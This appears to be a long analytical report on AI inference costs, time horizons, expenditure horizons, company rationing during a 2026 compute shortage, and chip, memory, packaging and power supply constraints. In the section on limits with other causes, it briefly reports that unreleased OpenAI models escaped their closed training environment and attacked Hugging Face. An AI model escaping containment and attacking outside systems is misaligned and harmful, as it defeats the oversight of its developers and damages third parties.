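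The cost of the newest capability has changed less steadily, rising and then falling. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, cost $9,940 to run through Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, twice as much as Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). Its successor, Fable 5.1, cost another 20% more per task (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, 2026), but Fable 5.2 had token prices 20% lower. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

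The two trends determine how long a new capability stays too expensive to use. If it costs K at first, is worth paying for at K*, and its cost falls by a factor f each year, the wait is log(K / K*) / log(f) years. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and customers would pay $500, the wait is two years at f = 10, 2.9 years at f = 5 and 4.2 years at f = 3.

### The dispute over hourly cost

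METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and many forecasts of AGI extrapolate this trend. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much models cost per hour of human work they replace, on tasks at their time horizon. If that cost is rising, the trend reflects higher spending as well as better models.

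Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against money spent on each task. The line for humans is nearly straight, since eight hours of an engineer's time costs about eight times as much as one. Each model's curve rises and then flattens. On each curve, Ord marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and "saturation", where a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At the sweet spots, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human. They were much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or about $525 for a job that a human would do for $180, and it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence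 that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that real use of agents will increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

The chart is weak evidence, as Ord partly concedes. It covers a handful of models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that he suspects were several times too high. The chart is better evidence that the curves flatten, as they do for every model in it.

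Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, replied with contrary findings. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at successive models' time horizons has not risen, and it is no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour using Ord's figure of $120 an hour for a human, slows the growth of the horizon only a little. Similarly, METR's David Rein said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR limited its agents to about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what a human would. However, Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive.

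The flattening that Ord found explains much of Redwood's result about the cap. At saturation, the horizon grows as the tenth root of spending. If that also held at lower spending, cutting the budget 32-fold would shorten the horizon by a factor of 32^0.1, or about 1.4. If horizons double every four months, as Rein tentatively estimates for models since 2024, that is about two months of progress. The real loss is larger because the curves steepen as spending falls toward the sweet spot, but the last dollars of a model's budget extend its horizon very little.

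The remaining disagreement is whether the cost ratio at release is rising. If it rises threefold a year while the cost of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year, each year's new capability takes about eight months longer to become affordable than the previous year's did. Affordable capability then advances at only 60% of the speed of the headline trend. If the ratio is flat, as Redwood found, the wait stays constant and affordable capability advances as fast as the headline trend. Redwood's comparison tests this more directly because it follows the ratio from model to model.

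Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies instead that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, even o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human's $120 in six to eight months. Epoch AI adds that the fall may slow, since very small models may never make good general agents. It also notes that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other use.

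The evidence above comes from well-defined tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. A flat cost ratio on such tasks may not hold for a job that requires long familiarity with a company.

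### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is the better buy only below that amount.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two leading contestants, and an AI model's estimates from the code, suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. After careful retesting, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed no improvement. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. METR estimates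 that humans have put $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

The figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If humans need only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The agents had 32 H100s throughout and used them wastefully, so experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost. The human contestants spent little on chips, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR thinks a more economical set-up would lower the agents' costs without changing the horizons much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so the levels were already out of date when METR published them.

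The shape of the curve matters more than its level. Beyond the horizon, extra money spent on the same agent gains less than the same money spent on people, and once the agent's curve is flat it gains nothing. No amount of compute would then be enough for that model to do the work, so a forecaster who reports a compute ratio of 0.1 would be wrong to infer that ten times the chips would close the gap. METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, when agents' returns no longer flatten faster than humans'. If that happened across all of AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research and development.

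### Trading training compute for cheaper running

Developers can lower the compute per success by using more compute in training. They can train a model of a given size for longer than usual, or distil a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Conversely, a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more if it reasons in more steps, or writes many answers and keeps the best.

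Epoch AI describes the trade with a formula. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, then

output = k × I × T^c

where k is a constant and c says how good the trade is. Each tenfold increase in T lets the developer cut I by a factor of 10^c for the same output. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling I alone then doubles output, and doubling both T and I quadruples it.

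For a fixed amount of output, the sum of training compute T and lifetime inference compute I is smallest when T = c × I, where c is the percentage by which inference compute falls when training compute rises by 1%. Suppose a model took 1 unit of compute to train and will use 9 units for inference over its life. If c = 1, training it with 3 units would cut inference to 3 and the total from 10 to 6. The extra training saves compute overall only if people use the model heavily, because training happens once while the saving comes with each request. The trade usually works over a few orders of magnitude at most, and no amount of training reduces the compute per token to zero.

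Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, is a much less efficient substitute for inference compute. Epoch AI's February reply reconstructs his argument from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching 100 times more inference would therefore take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which makes c about 0.5 in the formula above.

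Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so its gains bring higher running costs. But it doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's axes, the estimate rests on a few points, and one training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another in a separate experiment at much smaller scale. The value of c for reinforcement learning could therefore have changed a great deal since 2024.

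### Estimates from the human brain

AGI does not exist, so no one can measure how many tokens it uses or how often it succeeds. Some forecasters instead estimate how many operations per second it would take to match the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt.

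Carlsmith's main method counts the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), imitating the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. A second method uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Because the brain runs on about 20 watts, that minimum limits it to very roughly 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

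| FLOP per second | H100s at their rated speed |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.005 |
| 10^15 | 0.5 |
| 10^17 | 50 |
| 10^21 | 500,000 |

The range is too wide to show much about whether compute is scarce. At the low end, a single chip could run 200 human equivalents. At the high end, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have run only 40 human equivalents in total. The gotree agent, at 0.16 to 2.2 H100s, occupies chips with a rated speed of 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, close to Carlsmith's central figure. That may be a coincidence, since a language model and a brain work in very different ways.

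The estimates also assume software as good as the brain's, which the first AGI may not have. And they count only arithmetic, not memory. If a system needed one byte of memory for each synapse, it would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the system would need at least 1,250 chips for memory, even if the arithmetic needed only half of one.

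## How to tell whether a compute shortage is limiting what is deployed

Estimates of supply and need are so rough that the compute ratio calculated from them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the gotree example, one copy might need 0.16 or 2.2 H100s. Developers know their own position much better, and they have to ration their models when they run short of chips. Outsiders can watch this rationing and chip rental prices, but neither proves a shortage, because companies also hold models back for safety, legal and commercial reasons.

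### How companies ration a scarce model

A developer without enough chips can accept less work, do less computing on each request, or take chips away from its other products.

The simplest way to reduce use is to charge more. In early April 2026 OpenAI switched companies from per-message to per-token pricing for its coding agent Codex, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Usage quotas cap use without changing the price. The coding tool Windsurf adopted daily and weekly quotas in March, and in April GitHub set new limits on its Copilot assistant, citing rapid growth and heavy simultaneous use. Peak-hour limits reduce use only when the servers are busiest. Anthropic began using them in late March, and for a time it also doubled customers' allowances outside peak hours.

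A developer can reduce the computing done per request by lowering a model's default reasoning effort, so that it writes fewer tokens before it answers, or by substituting a smaller model. Heim told Scientific American that Anthropic had started to make Claude Sonnet, which is cheaper to run and less capable, the default. These methods are the hardest for outsiders to detect because the service keeps running and the price stays the same.

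In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video generator, partly to move compute to coding and business tools. The app closed in April, and the developer version was to follow in September. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke to the Wall Street Journal about "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute" (quoted in Tunguz 2026).

A developer can also delay a model, offer it to only a few customers, or keep it for its own staff. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman pointed out that Anthropic's engineers were already working with Mythos while outsiders could get it only for cybersecurity (*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Second Thoughts, 2026). This kind of rationing creates the widest gap between the capability that exists and the capability that is deployed.

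### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its coding agent, Claude Code, became a hit in 2025, and late that year its executives realised they were running out of compute. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company limited free use and raised some prices. Demand kept growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to above $30 billion by April, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by The Decoder. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the service that developers use to reach Claude was available 98.95% of the time. That is about 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that is standard for cloud companies.

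On 6 May Anthropic announced a deal to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with the chips due within the month. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company that day doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, stopped reducing individual subscribers' limits at peak hours and raised developers' limits on its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described the five-hour caps as lifted, but Anthropic only doubled them. Colossus 1 added roughly a quarter to the compute that Anthropic had used at the end of 2025. Doubling a limit can require much less than double the compute, presumably because most subscribers never reach it.

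The relief did not extend to Anthropic's next model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until there was enough capacity to put the model back, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). A government order interrupted that plan, and Anthropic moved the deadline to July. From 20 July, subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans could spend half of their weekly allowance on Fable, while those on the $20 Pro plan had to pay by use. The Decoder reported that a bonus period ended the same day, which cut regular limits by 33%. The most that subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans could spend on Fable therefore fell to a third of what their total allowance had been during the bonus period.

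The rules were much the same in early December. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, free users have no access to any Fable model, and Pro subscribers pay by use. Subscribers on the larger plans can still put up to half of their weekly limits toward Fable, which uses up those limits faster than other models do.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July 2026 and ran short of computing capacity within days. On 19 July it announced that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity. It stopped selling new subscriptions, promising to reopen sales "in batches", but did not change existing ones (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users had also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July.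 Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can serve it, so its use is no longer limited by one company's hardware.

In mid-November DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, limited its free users. After less than two hours, some were told that the servers were busy and that they had reached their daily limit, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek also cut the longest input it accepts to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations that had been idle for a week, though some users found theirs blocked after three days. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes this as the company's first limit on free use since its founding. DeepSeek had tightened some rules in May, but those seemed to target people running automated programs through the free service. American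 export controls further constrain Chinese developers, so their shortages are weak evidence about supply elsewhere.

### What chip rents show

Quotas show one company's position. The hourly price of renting a chip shows how hard buyers in general are competing for hardware.

The hourly rent of a Blackwell chip rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 in early April 2026, according to the Ornn Compute Price Index. Between January and late October, rents rose 120% for the B200, a Blackwell model, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn data that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more than it had in January. Chips normally lose value as newer ones do the same work for less, so rising rents on old chips mean that buyers can't get enough new ones.

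The H100 and H200 have the same rated computing speed, but the H200 has nearly twice the memory and reads it faster. On 28 November an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and an H200 for $6.88, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Buyers were paying 2.3 times as much for a chip that a count in H100-equivalents treats as equal to an H100. Memory was probably scarcer than arithmetic capacity, as one would expect if much of the demand came from agents with long contexts.

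Rental prices from different sources are hard to compare. EconoTimes found that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. An apparent rise in rents could therefore come from switching from one measure to the other. The price-reporting service Platts, part of S&P Global Energy, has launched daily assessments for four Nvidia chips, quoted both per hour and per million output tokens, which should make it easier to compare prices over time.

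Chip rents are also a poor guide to whether any single developer is short of compute. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and chip deals through 2045, most of which it can't cancel. A company with that much under contract may have spare chips when rents are high, or too few when rents are low if its contracted data centres are late.

The first signs that the shortage was easing came at the end of November. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic was letting a lease on about 50,000 H200s lapse. SpaceX was offering those chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, when Ornn's current price was $6.53. A seller who accepts 23% less for later delivery probably expects rents to fall.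 But SpaceX is only one seller, and it also has to find renters for the newer chips it is receiving. Elon Musk had also said a week earlier that Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX and might want far more.

Other evidence from the same weeks points to a continuing shortage. The H200's rental price rose 14.7% in the week to 28 November. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Altman said supply still lagged behind demand in the short term, but also warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, also said that demand was outpacing supply, though a chip seller would be expected to say so. The shortage had not ended by December, but it was no longer clearly getting worse for the large American developers.

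### Limits that have other causes

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to roughly forty organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Tunguz attributed the restriction to both capacity and security. A June release described in *Behold Mythos!* helps to separate the two, because Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, and went to the public. Claude Mythos 5 lacked them and went to selected partners. Both cost the same per token, and a request to either must take about the same chip time, so a lack of chips can't explain why only Mythos 5 was restricted. Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.2 in November. Any paying customer can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with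 another staff-level engineer’*.

Even after Anthropic had safeguards good enough for a public release, it had enough chips to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only a short time. The security restriction had hidden a compute limit that would have applied anyway. A forecaster who expects a restricted model to spread as soon as the restriction ends should therefore check whether the developer has enough chips to serve it.

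Fable 5 also shows that two restrictions on one model can have unrelated causes. Days after its launch, the US government blocked access for users in other countries on national security grounds. They regained access around the start of July, and within a week Anthropic announced that it would remove the model from subscriptions. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that this second decision was the company's own.

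OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in September, several weeks late because of a security incident. Over the summer, other unreleased OpenAI models had escaped the closed environment in which the company trained them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Newsbricks reports that OpenAI rebuilt parts of its safety tooling before launching Astra. The company first gave the model to business customers of its cybersecurity platform and told everyone else to expect it within days. Those extra days could have been due to safety concerns or a compute shortage, since releasing a model in stages limits both the risk and the load on the servers.

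Lower reasoning effort is the hardest case to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that in spring 2026 many users thought Claude had become worse, and some blamed a compute shortage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. In mid-April, it told the model to write less, which made its code worse. The bug also made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have taken from the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected, so some of what looked like tighter rationing was probably caused by the bug.

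Newman interprets the same events as botched attempts to free up capacity. The timing of the change to the default effort setting is evidence against this. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April, when outages were frequent and the SpaceX chips were still a month away, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had lowered the setting mainly to save chips. However, slow answers are partly a compute problem too, because a server that handles more users at once generates text more slowly for each of them.

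### Three tests

Restrictions that tighten when demand rises, such as at midday or within days of a popular launch, suggest a chip shortage. Anthropic's peak-hour limits and Moonshot's pause both fit this pattern. Restrictions that don't follow demand are weaker evidence against a shortage, because a company can set a fixed quota that reflects its average capacity. *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, reports that users complained in August of reaching their limits at four in the morning, but those complaints don't rule out a shortage.

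**Does the limit lift when capacity arrives?** Anthropic's limits lifted in May when it gained capacity. But the test can miss a shortage, because a developer can widen access to one model by taking chips from other work. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 would return to subscriptions when there was enough capacity. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thinks that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than sufficient capacity, forced Anthropic to do this, and wonders whether it would have to cut back on training to make room.

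Limits on access that depend on a customer's identity, country or purpose usually come from safety policy or law. Limits that depend on how much the customer pays or uses are typical of a compute shortage, but a company with plenty of chips might also reserve its best model for its most expensive plan to sell more subscriptions to that plan.

| Limit | Follows load? | Lifts with new capacity? | Depends on the customer? | Most likely cause |
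|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's peak-hour limits, March–May | Yes | Yes | By plan | Compute |
| Pause in Kimi K3 subscriptions, July | Yes | Moonshot promised so | New customers only | Compute |
| DeepSeek's free limits, November | Yes, by its notices | Too early to tell | Free users only | Compute |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, March | No | No, ended earlier | No | Slow answers |
| Mythos models | No | No | Approved organisations only | Hacking ability |
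| Fable 5 blocked abroad, June | No | No | By country | Government order |
| GPT-6 Astra's delay | No | No | No | Safety incident |

### Who loses access first

A developer short of chips loses the least money by first cutting the users who bring in the least revenue per hour of chip time. Developers therefore cut free users first, as DeepSeek and Anthropic did. They can also easily turn away people who have not yet signed up, as Moonshot did, because they have made them no promises.

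Flat-rate subscribers come next, and the heaviest users cost the most to serve. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a $20 subscription would cover 500,000 output tokens a month even if the input were free. Meta's employees averaged about a million tokens a day, so one of them would use that up in half a day. This helps explain why Anthropic leaves Fable out of its $20 plan, and why in the spring it stopped outside tools such as OpenClaw from drawing on subscribers' allowances.

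Customers who pay by the token keep access longer because each request brings in revenue. They can also pay for faster output, as with Fable 5.2's "fast mode", which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. A developer's own staff are likely to lose access last, since there are few of them and their work produces the next model.

### The dispute over equal access

Ord argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that $20 a month no longer bought access to the best AI system in the world, as it had for a short time. That equality lasted while developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs, whose cost all users share. When a model improves by reasoning for longer, every request costs more. Ord took OpenAI's introduction of a plan at ten times the standard price as the start of a series of increasingly expensive tiers.

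Whether such tiers pay for more chips depends on how many people buy them. A million subscribers at $20 a month bring in $20 million a month. If a fifth of them move up to a $200 plan, those 200,000 people alone bring in $40 million. If only a twentieth do, they bring in $10 million, and the developer has less reason to add a more expensive tier.

Newman made a similar case in 2026, with agents as the main cause. An engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Newman was paying $200 a month each to Anthropic and OpenAI. He expected the same capabilities to cost $20 a month a year later, but he also expected to be spending more by then because he would want whatever was newest. He quotes the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who notes that falling costs may make Mythos-level AI cheap next year without making its successor any cheaper than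 Mythos was.

Last year's capability can therefore become more widely available while the newest becomes scarcer. The newest models use more compute per task, and people give them longer tasks, so they take up the chips freed when older tasks need less compute.

A compute shortage slows the spread of existing capabilities. Newman's forecast implies that the price of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, but hardware doesn't get cheaper when chips are scarce. If compute per task falls threefold in a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, while H100 rent rises 35%, the price of the capability falls only 2.2-fold. At that rate, a capability that costs ten times what ordinary users will pay would take 2.9 years to reach them instead of one. This probably overstates the delay, since large developers rent on long contracts and keep adding more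 efficient chips.

Epoch AI expects much the same division but is less worried about it. It predicts that if demand outruns supply, tokens from the largest models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. The large models will be used for work such as coding, where the latest capability is worth a high price. Everyday users need not lose anything they already have, because efficiency is improving fast enough for small models to match today's best soon.

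The two sides mostly agree about what will happen but differ over which comparison matters. A person who wants help with a tax form is better off every year, as Epoch AI argues, even if somebody else has a stronger model. A small software firm that competes with users of that stronger model may be worse off, which is Newman's concern, and so may a hospital defending its computers against an attacker with newer tools.

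Ord worries most that a company could use a million times the usual compute on its own best model for some important internal purpose, or that a government could have it do so. Cheap small models do not address this worry. Many existing AI rules apply only to deployed models. When everyone used the same systems, the public could assume that developers had nothing much better. Ord wants governments to require companies to report what their best internal systems can do.

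## How to project the supply of compute

Whether the 2026 shortage lasts depends on how fast companies can add chips. A factory prints each chip's circuits, memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside it, and a packaging plant joins the two. The finished chip then needs space in a data centre and electricity. The step with the least capacity limits the total, and that step changes over time. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the limit was once packaging, then power and data centres, and that in 2026 it moved back to the chips themselves.

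### Chip fabrication

Chip factories, or fabs, print circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and others. In October 2026 it told investors that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC had first checked its customers' finances, building sites and power supplies, and still found more demand than it could meet.

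TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only 5 to 9% a year. The supply of AI chips could grow much faster because their designs improved and because TSMC and the memory makers moved capacity over from phones and PCs. Patel thinks there is little capacity left to move, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

Patel estimates that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and Epoch AI estimates four to five years including permits and preparation. Fitting an existing fab with better equipment takes about two years. TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects output of its newest generation, 2 nanometres, to more than double in 2027. A second Arizona fab should start production in the third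 quarter of that year, and an extra 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. Wei said that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way.

Later in the decade the limit may be a single machine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest layers of a chip. Patel works out how many of them AI needs:

- A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, each of which goes through an EUV tool 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, or about 2 million with the memory and other chips.
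- A tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
- A gigawatt of chips a year therefore needs about 3.5 tools.

The world has 250 to 300 EUV tools. Patel expected ASML to raise its output from 70 a year to a little over 100 by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could support at most 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

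ASML has since brought its plans forward. ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 tools for 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 110 tools in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected. By October, ASML no longer expected to meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and was looking for ways to expand further (dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026)). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Even so, if ASML made 110 tools a year from 2028 to 2030, the total would reach only about 755 tools and the ceiling about 215 gigawatts.

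That ceiling is still some way off. In August, Patel estimated in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that companies would add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. At 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt, that takes about 105 tools, or 35–42% of those installed. Patel expects EUV to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. A gigawatt of Rubin chips requires about 170,000 DRAM wafers, three times the number of 3-nanometre wafers it requires.

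Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers, expect the memory shortage to last for years even though they are investing more (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Samsung expects it to run to 2028. It has in effect allocated all its HBM for 2027, and it thinks long-term contracts may cover 60–70% of its capacity up to 2030, according to *三星喊記憶體缺到2028 預估長期供貨協議將包下七成產能* (聯合新聞網). Newer types of HBM also use larger dies and more manufacturing steps, so each wafer yields fewer chips.

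SK Hynix expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, and blames difficult manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build plants (TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026)). One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't start until 2030 (Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026)).

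Memory makers benefit when people believe memory will stay scarce. SK Hynix reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion alongside its forecast that the shortage will last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The research firm TrendForce instead expects memory prices to stabilise by mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028, when new factories open (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). In July, investors were already worrying about a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*), and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to the risk of overcapacity.

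The two sides differ less about AI chips than about memory in general. TrendForce's forecast rests largely on weaker demand for phones and PCs, and Samsung has already allocated its HBM for 2027, so supply looks tight that year on either view. If memory prices fall in 2028 because new factories open, chipmakers can build more AI chips. In TrendForce's pessimistic case, prices fall partly because cloud companies order fewer AI servers, so lower prices would suggest that compute was growing more slowly.

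AI also cannot take much more memory from other products. Newman, in Second Thoughts, cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use 69% of DRAM capacity in 2027. Taking all the rest would raise AI's DRAM supply by only 45%.

### Packaging

Most AI chips go through a TSMC process called CoWoS, which joins the processor and its memory stacks on one base. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts CoWoS capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives 130,000 and 200,000. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want 180,000 a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If the capacity estimates are for the end of each year, both imply an average of about 165,000 a month in 2027, about 8% less than the demand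 DIGITIMES expects.

Some of the overflow is going to other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor. TSMC can also expand packaging faster than it can build fabs, although the equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Testing may turn out to be the slow step. Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips did, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

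The only capacity figure for 2028 is 260,000 wafers a month, from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) by AsiaAI.FYI, a newsletter that summarises Asian technology news. The newsletter expects the bottleneck to last through at least 2028. That may be too pessimistic, because an 8% gap is small compared with growth of 15–30% a year.

### Data centres and grid power

Patel expects companies to add 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, and that a gigawatt site or a power plant to supply it usually takes two to three. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after planning it.

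Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so companies now pay for them well ahead. Part of Google's capital spending in 2026 went on deposits for turbines that it will need in 2028 and 2029. Patel considers data centres and power far simpler to expand than chip production. TSMC's check of American power supplies supports his view, though TSMC, as a chipmaker, has an interest in that conclusion.

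Local politics may be harder to plan for than construction. In August Patel described a ban on data centres in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. Data-centre measures lost heavily in the November midterm elections.

### Finance

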